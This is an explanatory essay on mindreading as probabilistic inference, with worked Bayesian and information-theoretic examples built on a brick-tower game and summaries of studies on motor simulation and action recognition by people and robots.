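# Mindreading as Inference: Estimating Another Agent's Actions, Intentions and Beliefs from What Can Be Observed

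## The observer's problem and the model of the observed agent

Psychologists and cognitive scientists use "mindreading" to mean the ordinary ability to work out what another agent is doing, intends and believes. An observer perceives only the agent's movements and the traces they leave, and has to infer the intentions and beliefs behind them. Since several causes can usually produce the same effect, one influential approach treats mindreading as statistical inference, in which the observer considers several hypotheses about the agent and assigns each a probability based on what is visible.

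Suppose two people are building a tower of coloured bricks. One of them, the agent, reaches towards a mixed pile of red and blue bricks. The other, the observer, has to place the next brick and wants to know which colour the agent is about to pick up, what pattern the agent has in mind for the tower, and whether the agent has noticed that the red bricks are running out. Pezzulo (2011), in *Shared representations as coordination tools for interactions*, used the tower to illustrate a theory of joint action, and in an appendix he expressed the observer's problem in probability notation. Pezzulo and Dindo (2011), in *What should I do next?*, turned the game into an experiment in which a human and a computer built the tower together. Only the human knew the pattern (red, blue, red, blue and so on), and the computer had to infer it from the human's actions.

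### How the agent produces what the observer sees

Pezzulo starts from a generative model, a probabilistic account of how hidden causes produce observable effects. The hidden causes at the top are the agent's beliefs (B) and intentions (I). Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true of the task and the wider context, and an intention is the aim that makes the agent choose one action over another. Beliefs and intentions together determine an action (A), a goal-directed act such as picking up a red brick. The action determines the motor primitives (MP) that carry it out, which are basic movement routines such as a reach or a grasp. The movements change the state of the world (S), and the observer perceives only part of that state, the observables (O).

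Suppose the agent intends to build a tower of five red bricks and believes that the red ones are on the left of the pile. The agent therefore chooses to pick up a red brick, reaches left and closes a hand around it. The pile now has one brick fewer. But the agent's arm blocks the view, so the observer sees the arm move left but doesn't see the brick.

As a product of probabilities, the chain reads

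P(B, I, A, MP, S, O) = P(B) × P(I|B) × P(A|B, I) × P(MP|A) × P(S|MP) × P(O|S)

where the upright bar means "given". Each factor mentions only the immediate causes of the thing in question, and this is a substantive assumption. It implies, for instance, that once the action is fixed the intention makes no further difference to the movement. That could be false of people, who may well grasp a brick one way to stack it and another way to throw it. The factor for S is also a simplification. The state of the world depends on its own previous state as well as on the agent, and on whatever the observer has just done. Pezzulo allows for both, and notes that observers can subtract the changes they know they made themselves.

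The chain describes planning when read from left to right. An intention corresponds to a goal, which is a future state of the world such as five stacked red bricks, and the agent picks the action that, given its beliefs, should lead to that state. Mindreading is inference in the opposite direction, from O towards B and I.

### The probability involved

A conditional probability P(X|Y) is the probability of X when Y holds. If the agent's arm drifts left in eight out of ten turns in which the agent goes for a blue brick, then P(left|blue) is 0.8. The observer wants the converse, P(blue|left), which can be quite different.

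Bayes' rule connects them:

P(A|O) = P(O|A) × P(A) / P(O)

P(A) is the prior, the probability of the action before the present observation. P(O|A) is the likelihood, the probability of the observation if the agent is performing that action. P(A|O) is the posterior, the probability of the action after the observation. In an invented example, the agent has picked red in 70% of turns so far, so the priors are 0.7 for red and 0.3 for blue. The agent's arm now drifts left, which has likelihood 0.8 if the agent is going for blue and 0.2 if it is going for red. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.24 for blue and 0.14 for red. Dividing these by their sum, P(O) = 0.38, gives posteriors of 0.63 for blue and 0.37 for red, so the observer now considers blue more likely than red.

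Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures in bits how uncertain the observer is across all the hypotheses. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of one bit, four have two bits, and certainty has zero. In the example, entropy rises from 0.88 bits before the observation to 0.95 bits after it, so the observer is *less* sure than before which brick is coming. This happens because the evidence counted against the more likely colour and left the two colours almost equally likely. If the arm had drifted right, entropy would have fallen to 0.46 bits. The average over the two drifts, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.65 bits, which is below the starting value. A single observation can make an observer more uncertain, but the average entropy over all possible observations is never higher than the starting entropy, provided that the observer's probabilities are right.

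### What the observer may want to know

The chain allows several different questions about the agent, and the notation keeps them apart.

- P(A) is the probability of an action before the observer has seen any of the present movement. A known preference for red bricks raises it for red, and so does a red brick lying within easy reach.
- P(A|O) is the probability that the agent is picking up a blue brick, given the movement the observer sees.
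- P(A|I, O) is the probability of the same action for an observer who sees the same movement and also knows which tower the agent is trying to build.
- P(I|O) is the probability that the agent is trying to build an all-red tower, given the bricks and movements seen so far.
- P(B|O) is the probability that the agent believes the red bricks to be used up, whether or not they are.

The first three expressions are Pezzulo's. The last two extend his notation to intentions and beliefs, which he describes in words as further levels at which an observer can make estimates. He mentions P(A|O) and P(A|I, O) only in passing, as the more laborious alternatives to P(A|SR), the probability of an action given a shared representation (the beliefs, intentions and actions on which the two partners are already aligned). The appendix contains no derivation of how P(A|O) and P(A|I, O) differ or by how much, and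 no explanation of where an observer would get I. The source of I matters because an observer who has to infer the intention from the same movement is in a different position from one who was told it.

The expressions containing A also don't specify when the action takes place. Recognising the agent's current action and predicting its next one are different problems. O already contains some evidence of the current action, so the observer can check how well each candidate fits the movement. To predict the next action, which has not yet left any evidence, the observer has to rely on things that persist from one turn to the next: the agent's intention, its beliefs, and the half-built tower.

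Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, keep the two steps separate in their mathematics. Their observer first computes a posterior over the agent's possible goals from the behaviour seen so far, and then predicts new behaviour by averaging over those goals:

P(new behaviour | behaviour seen) = Σ P(new behaviour | goal) × P(goal | behaviour seen)

with the sum running over all the goals under consideration. Suppose the tower so far is red, blue, red. The observer gives probability 0.8 to the hypothesis that the agent wants alternating colours and 0.2 to the hypothesis that the agent does not care. If the next brick is blue with probability 0.9 on the first hypothesis (people make slips) and 0.5 on the second, the prediction for blue is 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82. The observer has made a fairly confident forecast without settling what the agent wants.

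Baker and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on sixteen adults, who watched animations of a mouse running through a box to a piece of cheese. In one condition the mouse always took a roughly direct path. In the other it ran first to an unmarked point in the middle of the box and then to the cheese. The first run was identical in both conditions. After each of four runs, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 which of two paths the mouse would take from a new starting point. They kept favouring the direct path when the runs were direct. When the mouse made detours, they favoured the direct path just as much at first, but became more confident of the detour with every run. This is expected if people weigh a low prior for the unmarked point being a goal against accumulating evidence for it. But the ratings are averaged over participants, and an average can rise smoothly even if each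 person switches abruptly from one goal to the other.

### Why a mind is harder to estimate than a pile of bricks

Pezzulo's main claim about mindreading is that it has the same form as a familiar engineering problem, estimating a hidden physical state. For example, a navigator who wants to know a ship's true position has only noisy instrument readings. A standard method, the Kalman filter, repeatedly predicts the next position from the last one and corrects the prediction with the new reading. This gives an estimate of P(S|O). An observer of the tower also needs such an estimate, for instance to keep track of bricks hidden behind an arm. In Pezzulo's account, mindreading is harder because the system that generates the observations is richer.

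The observer's problem grows quickly when an agent is added. Suppose the bricks are in four closed boxes, each holding either all red bricks or all blue ones. The hidden physical state then has 16 possible values, or four bits if all are equally likely. Now add an agent who wants to build a tower of five bricks. The agent could have any of 32 colour patterns in mind and could believe any of 16 things about the boxes, even if we ignore degrees of belief. That makes 512 combinations of intention and belief, or nine bits, in addition to the four for the boxes. Seeing which box the agent opens first gives the observer at most two bits.

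Pezzulo argues that assuming the agent is built like the observer makes the task manageable. The observer can then take for granted that intentions guide actions and actions guide movements, and has to find only the values of the variables. There are 3,781,503 ways of connecting six variables with arrows so that no path leads back to its start, and the assumption leaves only one of them. Pezzulo mentions two families of methods that start from this assumption. In motor simulation, the observer runs their own movement models and compares the results with what they see. In inverse planning, the observer looks for the goal that would make the observed actions a sensible plan.

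Assuming that the agent is like the observer lets the observer's own habits bias the estimate. A left-handed builder who models a right-handed partner on herself will wrongly expect the partner to reach with the left hand. The assumption is also stronger than necessary, because the argument needs only some constraint on the agent's structure, and likeness to the observer is just one source of such a constraint.

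### Treating the agent as if it had beliefs and intentions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett makes a weaker assumption in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He considers a person playing chess against a computer and distinguishes three ways of predicting its moves. From the physical stance, the player works out what the circuits will do from the laws of nature. From the design stance, the player follows the program, trusting that the machine works as designed. Both are hopeless in practice against a good chess computer, and the player's best chance is to ask what the most rational move would be, given the goals of chess and the information the machine has about the position. This is the intentional stance, which means ascribing beliefs and desires to a system and predicting that it will do what is reasonable given them.

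The definition does not require that the computer really has beliefs. Dennett points out that a player makes the same predictions whether they speak of the machine's "information-store and goal-specifications" or of what it believes and wants. Later, in *Precis of the intentional stance*, Dennett (1988) counts as an intentional system anything whose performance can be predicted this way, "whatever its innards". For the observer of the tower, then, B and I are variables in the observer's own model, worth including if they help to predict the next brick, and the partner can be a machine or a living thing. The stance does require the system to be rational, or nearly so, and Dennett concedes that its predictions fail where the system has design flaws or where its goals and information do not single out one best move.

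His account also shows that an observer cannot work out a belief and a desire separately from one piece of behaviour, a difficulty that the symbolic notation hides. Anybody would predict that a mouse that sees a cat to its left and cheese to its right will go right, but the prediction depends on both a belief about where the cat is and a desire to avoid it. Baker and colleagues give an example of inference from behaviour, in which a woman walking down a street suddenly turns round and starts to run. She may have realised that she was going the wrong way, remembered something she left behind, or seen somebody she wants to avoid. Dennett holds that ascriptions of belief and desire have to depend on each other, and that their only other basis is the system's needs for survival, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that it is well designed.

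He also notes that when such a prediction fails, people first suppose that the person did not hear, did not know, or cared more about something else, and only later doubt the person's rationality. In terms of the chain, they change the values of B and I and keep the arrows fixed. This is sensible when the arrows are roughly right, but it also lets people keep the same chain after many failed predictions, since some belief would nearly always have made the behaviour reasonable.

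Dindo, Donnarumma and colleagues (2015), in *The intentional stance as structure learning*, apply Dennett's idea to generative models. They treat the intentional stance as a ready-made, simplified guess at the structure behind another's behaviour, which spares the learner a search through all possible structures. A child who watches an adult assemble furniture with a screwdriver may know neither the action nor the purpose, but can assume that the actions serve some purpose and learn the rest from there. Similarly, their model starts with a fixed hierarchy in which intentions organise sequences of actions, and adds new actions and intentions as it observes new behaviour. Their evidence that this helps comes from computer simulations, not from children. The model also has no variable for belief, so if a builder opened an empty box because he thought it held red bricks, the model could explain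 this only by an intention that opening an empty box would serve.

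## What knowing the intention adds to estimating the action

P(A|I, O) differs from P(A|O) only in that it also conditions on the intention, and the rules of probability fix how the two are related. Applying these standard rules to Pezzulo's notation determines how much an observer gains from knowing the intention and when knowing it does not help at all, but it makes no claim about how people read minds.

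### An average over intentions

The agent acts with one intention or another, so the probability of an action is the sum of its joint probabilities with each possible intention: P(A|O) = Σ P(A, I|O). By the definition of conditional probability, each term in that sum equals P(A|I, O) × P(I|O). Therefore

P(A|O) = Σ P(A|I, O) × P(I|O)

with the sum running over every intention the observer considers possible. The estimate made without the intention is an average of the estimates made with it, and the weights are the probabilities of the intentions after the observer has seen the movement.

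This requires no assumption about the agent, only that the observer's probabilities are consistent with each other. It also limits the estimate of an observer who doesn't know the intention. If red has probability 0.93 for an agent who wants one tower and 0.27 for an agent who wants another, then P(A|O) must lie between 0.27 and 0.93, however the observer weights the two intentions.

Baker and colleagues' prediction formula has the same form, a sum over goals, but they use it to predict behaviour that has not happened yet. Here the observer is recognising an action already under way, so the same movement appears in both factors. The movement helps the observer judge which tower the agent wants and, for each tower, which brick the hand is going for.

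### Where the intention enters

Bayes' rule, with the intention held fixed, gives

P(A|I, O) = P(O|A, I) × P(A|I) / P(O|I)

The denominator is the same for every action, so only the product above it matters for comparing actions. In Pezzulo's chain, the intention affects what the observer sees only through the action. If that is right, P(O|A, I) equals P(O|A), and

P(A|I, O) ∝ P(O|A) × P(A|I)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The corresponding expression without the intention is P(A|O) ∝ P(O|A) × P(A). The likelihood is identical in the two, and the prior P(A) has become P(A|I). So learning which tower the agent wants doesn't help the observer to see the hand any better. It changes what they expected the hand to do.

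Dindo and Chella (2013), in *What Will You Do Next?*, built this factorisation into a model of the brick-tower game. One set of probabilities links intentions to actions, and another links actions to motor primitives, with no direct link from intention to movement. Unlike Pezzulo, they call the pattern of the whole tower a "belief" and use "intention" for the aim of placing a brick of a particular colour next, so their "belief" corresponds to the intention in the tower example.

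The factorisation's independence assumption is plausible only if O is limited to the present movement. The half-built tower is also observable, but earlier actions produced it, so it is evidence about the intention that doesn't pass through the present action. The observer should use the tower as it stood before the reach to set P(I) and P(A|I), and keep P(O|A) for the reach itself.

### The calculation for one reach

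Suppose the agent could still want either an all-red tower (R) or an alternating tower whose next brick is blue (X), and the observer gives each a probability of 0.5. Agents make slips and can be wrong about where the bricks are, so an agent who wants R takes red with probability 0.9, and an agent who wants X takes red with probability 0.2. The agent now makes an ambiguous reach, o, which has probability 0.6 if the hand is going for red and 0.4 if it is going for blue.

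Before the reach, the probability of red is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Multiplying by the likelihoods gives 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33 for red and 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 for blue, so P(red|o) = 0.33/0.51 = 0.647. An observer who knows the agent wants R starts from 0.9 instead of 0.55. The products are then 0.54 and 0.04, so P(red|R, o) = 0.931. An observer who knows the agent wants X starts from 0.2. The products are then 0.12 and 0.32, so P(red|X, o) = 0.273.

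| What the observer knows about the intention | Probability of red after the reach | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| R and X were equally likely before the reach | 0.647 | 0.937 |
| The agent wants R | 0.931 | 0.362 |
| The agent wants X | 0.273 | 0.845 |

The mixture formula recovers the first row from the other two. The reach has probability 0.58 if the agent wants R and 0.44 if the agent wants X, so observing it raises the probability of R from 0.5 to P(R|o) = 0.569. The weighted average is then 0.569 × 0.931 + 0.431 × 0.273 = 0.647.

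These numbers are easier to understand as odds. Observing the reach multiplies the odds of red against blue by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, whatever the agent wants. Before the reach, those odds are 9 to 1 if the agent wants R and 1 to 4 if it wants X. These differ by a factor of 36, so on this turn the intention affects the estimate far more than the movement does.

Knowing the intention matters so much here partly because the reach is so ambiguous. Suppose instead that the hand is almost touching a red brick, and that the probability of seeing this is 0.99 if the agent is taking red and 0.01 if the agent is taking blue. The probability of red is then 0.992 for an observer who doesn't know the intention, 0.999 for one who knows it is R and 0.961 for one who knows it is X, so knowing the intention hardly changes the estimate. It also adds nothing on a turn where both towers need the same colour next and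 the agent is equally reliable in building either, since P(A|I) is then the same for R and X.

### If the movement carries traces of the intention

*Communicative modulations of early action components support the prediction of distal goals* reviews research that found people reach for an object at different speeds depending on whether they will then place it carefully or throw it into a large box. In such cases the intention affects the movement directly, so the observer has to return to the general form, with P(O|A, I) in place of P(O|A).

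The effect on the estimate depends on what the trace distinguishes. Suppose that agents who want X tend to move more slowly, and that o is a fast reach. For these agents, let o be half as probable as before, 0.3 if they are taking red and 0.2 if they are taking blue. The ratio between the colours is still 1.5, so P(red|R, o) and P(red|X, o) stay at 0.931 and 0.273. But P(R|o) rises from 0.569 to 0.725, which raises P(red|o) from 0.647 to 0.75. The speed of the hand is useful evidence about colour only for an observer who doesn't already know the tower, because a fast reach makes R more likely.

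If the trace also changed the ratio between the colours, for instance because agents who want X exaggerate their reaches for blue, P(A|I, O) would change too. An observer who assumed independence would then misread the movement even if they knew the intention.

### Less uncertainty, on average

In the tower example, the observer's entropy after the reach is 0.937 bits. Learning the intention would reduce it to 0.362 bits if the agent wants R and to 0.845 bits if the agent wants X. Weighted by 0.569 and 0.431, these average 0.571 bits, so knowing the intention removes a little over a third of a bit on average.

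Learning the intention can never raise the observer's average uncertainty about the action, just as learning from a movement can't. The CUHK lecture slides *Some Useful Information Inequalities* state the general theorem, which in Pezzulo's notation gives H(A|I, O) ≤ H(A|O). The two sides are equal only if the intention adds no information about the action beyond what the movement already gives.

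As the lecture notes *Information theory* point out, this is true only on average, and learning a particular intention can leave the observer less certain, as one drift of the arm did earlier. Suppose the observer was nearly sure of the red tower from the start, with P(R) = 0.95. After the same reach, P(red|o) is 0.906 and the entropy is 0.450 bits. The agent then says that the tower is meant to alternate, which lowers the probability of red to 0.273 and raises the entropy to 0.845 bits. The observer knows more but is less certain, because their earlier confidence came from a mistaken view of the agent. The theorem still holds because the observer thought the alternating intention, X, was unlikely. After the reach, X has a probability of only 0.038, and the average entropy over the two intentions is 0.381 bits, which is below 0.450.

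### What people do with a stated goal

McDonough, Parrotta and colleagues (2025), in *Observers translate information about other agents' higher-order goals...*, tested whether people combine a stated intention with a movement in this way. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 54 participants each. Participants saw a man's hand from above, with two objects beyond it, such as a donut and a screwdriver. In the first two experiments, he expressed a need that only one of the objects would satisfy, such as "I'm starving". The hand then reached to the left, to the right or up the middle, and vanished after 250 to 400 milliseconds. Participants clicked where they had last seen the fingertip.

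Participants' clicks shifted towards the object that would serve the man's goal. On a screen standardised to 1920 by 1080 pixels, moving that object from the left to the right shifted the average click by 3.56 pixels in the first experiment, where participants first had to work out which object he wanted. In the second experiment they only listened to him, and the shift was 1.44 pixels, at the edge of statistical significance (p = .050). In the third experiment he mentioned what he did *not* want ("I'm really not hungry") and participants had to identify the unwanted object, and the shift disappeared. This counts against the idea that the sentences merely drew attention to one of the objects.

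The shift is in the direction that P(A|I, O) predicts, but two other results fit less well. If people multiply P(O|A) by P(A|I), the goal should matter most when the reach is ambiguous. The shift was larger for reaches up the middle (3.29 pixels) than for reaches to the side (2.10 pixels), but the difference was not significant (p = .096). And with only two objects on the screen, learning that the man doesn't want the donut should make the screwdriver more likely and shift the clicks away from the donut. The clicks did not move reliably in either direction. McDonough and colleagues had thought a shift away from the donut possible but unlikely, because in earlier research negation weakened the idea that a sentence brings to mind without replacing it with the opposite idea.

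The design also made the man's statements useless as predictions. McDonough and colleagues paired each direction of reach equally often with each position of the goal object, so an observer who had learned this would have set P(A|I) equal to P(A) and ignored what he said. Participants' clicks still shifted, perhaps because what people say usually predicts what they do. Reliability still seems to matter. In a study by Hudson, Nicholson and colleagues (2015), participants heard an actor announce that he would take or leave an object, then saw him reach for it or withdraw from it. McDonough and colleagues report that in later work with the same kind of task, the shifts grew as the actor's statements became better predictors of his behaviour.

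All of these experiments measure where people think they saw a hand. They are evidence that a stated goal affects how people see a reach, but a difference of a few pixels in the hand's reported position can't be converted into a probability that the man is reaching for the donut.

### Known, estimated and guessed intentions

The accuracy of P(A|I, O) depends on the intention the observer assumes. Suppose the agent wants the alternating tower but the observer assumes it wants the red one. After the ambiguous reach, this observer gives red a probability of 0.931, when the correct value is 0.273. An observer who assumes no particular intention gives it 0.647, which is also too high but much closer.

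A standard way to score such forecasts is by surprise, which is −log₂ of the probability the observer gave to what happened, so a lower score is better. If the agent wants X, the average surprise after this reach is 0.85 bits for an observer who knows the agent wants X, 1.26 bits for one who assumes nothing about what it wants, and 2.83 bits for one who assumes it wants R. Most of the 2.83 bits comes from the turns on which the agent takes a blue brick to which the observer had given a very low probability.

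An observer may know the intention, for example because the agent announced it and can be trusted. An observer may instead estimate it from the evidence and keep the uncertainty by using the mixture formula with weights of 0.569 and 0.431. Or the observer may pick the more likely intention, R, and treat it as a fact from then on.

Averaged over both intentions, the surprise is 0.571 bits for an observer who knows the intention, 0.937 bits for one who keeps the uncertainty and 1.43 bits for one who guesses R. So guessing is worse on average than not using the intention at all, even though R is the better guess. If the observer only has to name a colour, guessing does no harm in this example, because the guesser and the observer who keeps the uncertainty both say "red" and are right 64.7% of the time. An observer who knows the intention is right 84.3% of the time. But guessing gives the observer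 false confidence, which matters when deciding whether to place the next brick now or wait for a clearer view.

With more than two intentions, an observer who guesses the intention can also get the colour wrong. Suppose that after the reach the observer gives probability 0.4 to a pattern under which the agent is taking blue with probability 0.8, and 0.3 to each of two patterns under which the agent is taking red with probability 0.9. An observer who settles on the most likely pattern expects blue, but averaging over all three patterns gives red a probability of 0.62.

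Dindo and Chella's model makes a guess of this kind. It has a separate task model for each type of tower, calculates how well each one explains the movements so far, and selects the best. It then uses the selected tower to predict the next intention, which sets the priors for recognising the partner's next movement. Selecting one tower is simpler than carrying all of them forward, and it does little harm when one tower is far more probable than the rest, because the average over all the towers is then close to the estimate for that one.

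Their model can correct a wrong selection, since it treats each recognised action as a new observation and reconsiders the towers. But if the selected tower influences which action is recognised, using that action as evidence for the tower risks counting the observer's assumption as evidence for itself. Suppose the observer has selected R and sees the opposite kind of ambiguous reach, which has probability 0.4 if the hand is going for red and 0.6 if it is going for blue. This is weak evidence for blue and should lower P(R) from 0.5 to 0.429. But because the observer already expects red, P(red|R, O) is still 0.857. If they record the action as "red" and update as though they had seen the brick, P(R) rises to 0.818 instead.

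A clear enough movement stops this circular reasoning. If the hand is almost touching a blue brick, with the same 0.99 and 0.01 as before, even an observer committed to R recognises the action as blue, and P(R) falls to 0.111. For ambiguous movements, the observer can avoid the error by updating its belief about the tower directly from the observed reach, using P(O|I) = Σ P(O|A) × P(A|I). This sums over both colours and includes the expectation of red only once.

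### Why the intention is harder to obtain

An observer who sees only the reach cannot improve the estimate of the action by first inferring the intention from that reach. The inference gives P(R|o) = 0.569, and averaging over the intentions with that weight returns 0.647, the estimate the observer already had. Any improvement has to come from information beyond the reach, such as earlier turns or something the agent said.

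The reach is also worse evidence about the intention than about the action. Mutual information, written MI(X; Y), is the average reduction in the entropy of X from learning Y, and it is the same in both directions. If the intention acts only through the action, then intention, action and observables form a chain, I → A → O, in which O depends on I only by way of A. The data-processing inequality applies to any such chain. Xie, in slides for a course on information theory at Duke University, sums it up as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference", and gives two inequalities. In the notation of the tower, they are

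MI(I; O) ≤ MI(A; O) and MI(I; O) ≤ MI(I; A)

According to the first, the observables can't carry more information about the intention than about the action. Evidence about the intention is subject to noise at each link in the chain. The agent may slip and do something it didn't intend, and the reach may fit more than one action.

Suppose the observer can see only the two kinds of ambiguous reach, one favouring red by 0.6 to 0.4 and the other favouring blue by the same margin. If R and X are equally likely, the reach gives 0.029 bits about the colour and 0.014 bits about the tower. The second inequality limits what the observer could learn about the tower even from a perfect view. Seeing the brick itself would give 0.397 bits about the tower, which would still leave the observer uncertain because both kinds of agent sometimes take either colour. Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing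 the tower would also give the observer 0.397 bits about the colour, about fourteen times as much as the reach does.

The inequality holds only under the independence assumption. For example, if the speed of a reach reveals whether the agent means to stack or throw the brick, but not which colour of brick the agent is taking, the movement carries more information about the intention than about the action.

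The observer can still end up surer of the intention than of the action, because the inequality concerns only what the observables contribute, and the observer may have known a good deal beforehand. If P(R) is 0.95 before the ambiguous reach, the entropy after it is 0.235 bits for the tower and 0.450 bits for the colour. The observer is then surer of the plan than of the brick, but hardly any of the certainty about the plan comes from the reach, which only raised P(R) from 0.95 to 0.962. An intention can also last for many turns, so an observer can combine small amounts of evidence about it, while each reach for a brick is over in a second or so.

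Estimating P(A|I, O) is therefore the easier task for an observer who already knows the agent's intention. Inferring that intention is harder, and a single ambiguous reach provides very little evidence of it.

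## Recognising an action from its visible effects

So far the observer's calculations have started from a given likelihood, such as a probability of 0.6 for the ambiguous reach if the hand is going for red. A theory of action recognition has to explain where these likelihoods come from. According to motor simulation theories, people get them from their own motor system, which already has to predict where their own hands will go. *Motor Simulation via Coupled Internal Models Using Sequential Monte Carlo* (Dindo, Zambuto and Pezzulo, 2011) turns this idea into a probabilistic model and compares the model with human observers. Dindo and Chella later used it as the lower level of their model of the brick-tower game.

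### Running one's own movement models

The model combines two kinds of internal model from research on motor control. An inverse model takes the current position of the hand and a goal, and outputs a motor command to move the hand towards it. A forward model takes the current position and a motor command, and outputs the expected next position. When people reach for a brick themselves, the inverse model supplies the command and the forward model predicts the result before visual feedback arrives.

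To recognise somebody else's reach, the observer runs the same pairs of models without moving:

1. For each motor primitive, the inverse model computes the command the observer would issue if their own hand were where the agent's hand is.
2. The forward model uses this command to predict where the hand will be a moment later.
3. The observer compares each prediction with where the agent's hand actually goes. The smaller the error, the more probable the primitive.
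4. The resulting probabilities become the priors for the next moment, and the cycle repeats.

In the 2011 model, each primitive is a reach towards a particular object, so recognising the primitive also identifies the action. The initial priors come from context, such as the selected tower in Dindo and Chella's model.

The full update is

P(Xₜ|O₁:ₜ) = η × P(Oₜ|Xₜ) × ∫ P(Xₜ|Xₜ₋₁) × P(Xₜ₋₁|O₁:ₜ₋₁) dXₜ₋₁

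X stands for everything hidden at a given moment: the primitive, the motor command u and the true position of the hand, x. O₁:ₜ stands for all the observations up to time t, and η is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The integral takes every state the agent could have been in a moment ago, weights it by its probability and moves it forward in time. P(Oₜ|Xₜ) then corrects the result using the new observation. The internal models enter through the step forward in time:

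P(Xₜ|Xₜ₋₁) = P(uₜ|xₜ₋₁, MP) × P(xₜ|xₜ₋₁, uₜ, MP)

The first factor is the inverse model and the second is the forward model. Summing over the possible commands and positions gives P(MP|O₁:ₜ), the probability of each primitive given everything seen so far.

### Two steps of a reach

Suppose the agent's hand starts 6 cm from the edge of the table, a red brick is at 14 cm and a blue one is at 22 cm. The observer's own reaches cover half the remaining distance in each time step. The observer therefore predicts hand positions of 10 cm and then 12 cm for a reach to the red brick, and 14 cm and then 18 cm for a reach to the blue one. The two reaches are equally likely at first, and the observer's view of the hand has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 cm.

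The observer first sees the hand at 11 cm. With this kind of noise, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−error²/8), where 8 is twice the square of the standard deviation. The prediction for red is wrong by 1 cm and the prediction for blue by 3 cm, so the odds of red against blue are exp((9 − 1)/8) = 2.72. This gives red a probability of 0.731.

The observer next sees the hand at 13 cm. The errors are now 1 cm for red and 5 cm for blue, which multiplies the odds in favour of red by exp((25 − 1)/8) = 20.1. The odds are then 54.6 to 1 and the probability of red is 0.982, so the observer is almost sure which brick the hand is going for while it is still moving.

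This confidence depends on how precisely the observer can see the hand. If the noise were 4 cm instead of 2 cm, the probability of red after both observations would be only 0.731.

### Approximating the update with particles

The example is easy because each reach has one fixed prediction. In the full model, commands and positions are continuous and noisy, and the integral usually has no exact solution. Dindo and colleagues approximate it with a particle filter, which replaces the probability distribution with a limited number of weighted guesses, called particles.

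Each particle contains a primitive and a possible hand position. At every step, the filter moves each particle forward using the inverse and forward models of its primitive, with random noise added. It then gives more weight to particles whose predicted positions are closer to the observed one. The total weight of the particles that share a primitive approximates the probability of that primitive. The filter then resamples by drawing a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to weight, which tends to replace bad guesses with copies of good ones.

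In the brick example, 500 particles would start as about 250 for each colour. If they all followed the fixed predictions exactly, there would be about 366 for red and 134 for blue after the first step, and 491 and 9 after the second. Resampling focuses computation on the plausible reaches, but after another step or two there may be no blue particles left, and the filter then can't recover if the agent suddenly switches to the blue brick. Dindo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which also arises with actions that look alike until near the end.

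To remedy this, Dindo and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the filter's current estimate of the hand's position differs from a probability distribution centred on the new observation. When the divergence exceeds a threshold, the filter adds new particles, with primitives drawn from the original contextual prior. Particles could instead switch primitives at random at every step, but the filter would then use computation on very unlikely reaches.

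### The comparison with human observers

Dindo and colleagues recorded 30 video clips, lasting 1.5 seconds on average, of a person reaching for an object on a table. Some clips had two objects and others had up to five. In some, the person switched targets during the reach. Five students watched the clips, which paused at every frame, or every 40 milliseconds, and each time they indicated the target or answered that they didn't know. The model received the hand's position from a motion-capture device. It used 500 particles and started with equal prior probabilities for all the objects. A target counted as recognised once its probability had stayed above 0.7 for five consecutive frames.

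On average, the model reached this criterion before most of the students chose the right object, but the students were faster on clips with two objects and a switch. Dindo and colleagues suggest that once people notice such a switch, they know the target must be the other object, whereas the model shifts its probabilities gradually.

The experiment shows that a particle filter can recognise reaches in time to be useful, but it is poor evidence that people recognise them by motor simulation. It had only five observers, and the researchers set the model's confidence threshold of 0.7 by hand, so the comparison of speeds depends partly on that choice. The model's inverse models simply pulled the hand towards each object, and its forward models were all identical. A purely visual model that had learned what reaches look like could have made the same predictions, and Dindo and colleagues didn't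 test one.

### How earlier architectures score the predictions

*A unifying computational framework for motor control and social interaction* (Wolpert, Doya and Kawato, 2003) had already proposed using paired models in this way. Its architecture, MOSAIC, was originally a theory of how people control their own movements. For example, when someone lifts a teapot without knowing whether it is full or empty, MOSAIC runs a forward model for each possibility and compares the predictions with what the person feels. It then normalises the errors into "responsibilities", probabilities that determine how much each paired inverse model contributes to the next command.

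When one person observes another, MOSAIC feeds the observed person's current position into the observer's inverse models and compares the predictions with the observed person's next movement. The output is the sequence of modules that best explains the movement, which the observer can use to imitate it. Wolpert and colleagues also proposed a hierarchical version, in which higher levels represent sequences and goals and supply priors to lower levels, but they had not yet used it to simulate action understanding.

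MOSAIC makes each prediction from the observed position, whereas each particle continues from its own estimate. In the brick example, MOSAIC's second predictions would therefore start from 11 cm and be 12.5 cm for red and 16.5 cm for blue. If the errors are normalised separately at each step, the probability of red is 0.731 after the first step and 0.818 after the second. Using the first result as the prior for the second step would raise 0.818 to 0.924. Normalising each step separately discards earlier evidence, but makes it easier to follow an agent who keeps switching between movements.

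*Hierarchical attentive multiple models for execution and recognition of actions* (Demiris and Khadhouri, 2006) describes a robot architecture called HAMMER, which also runs inverse and forward models in pairs but doesn't compute probabilities. Each inverse model has a confidence score, which rises by 1 + N after a correct prediction and falls by the same amount after a wrong one, where N is the model's number of earlier correct predictions. In the paper's experiments the predictions were qualitative, such as that the hand would move closer to an object. Such predictions can't separate the two reaches in the brick example, because the hand gets closer to both bricks at both steps. If both scores start at zero, they both rise to 1 and then to 3.

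HAMMER's main addition is a way of directing attention. Each inverse model requests only the information it needs to carry out its own action, such as the arm's position, and the robot decides which request to serve. Demiris and Khadhouri tested this on eight videos of a person handling a can or an orange, using eight inverse models for approaching, picking up, dropping and moving away from each object. The robot recognised every action with and without the attention mechanism, and serving one model per frame instead of all eight reduced computation by 87.5%.

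### Do people need their own motor system?

If people could recognise an action only by simulating it, those who have never been able to perform it should have trouble recognising it. Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested this in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023) with eight people born without complete upper limbs, some of whom had shortened arms or a few fingers, and 27 people with typical limbs. Participants watched clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar, and each clip was lengthened in steps until they could name the action. The first group needed no more of the clip than the second, with a median of 4.3 steps against 4.7.

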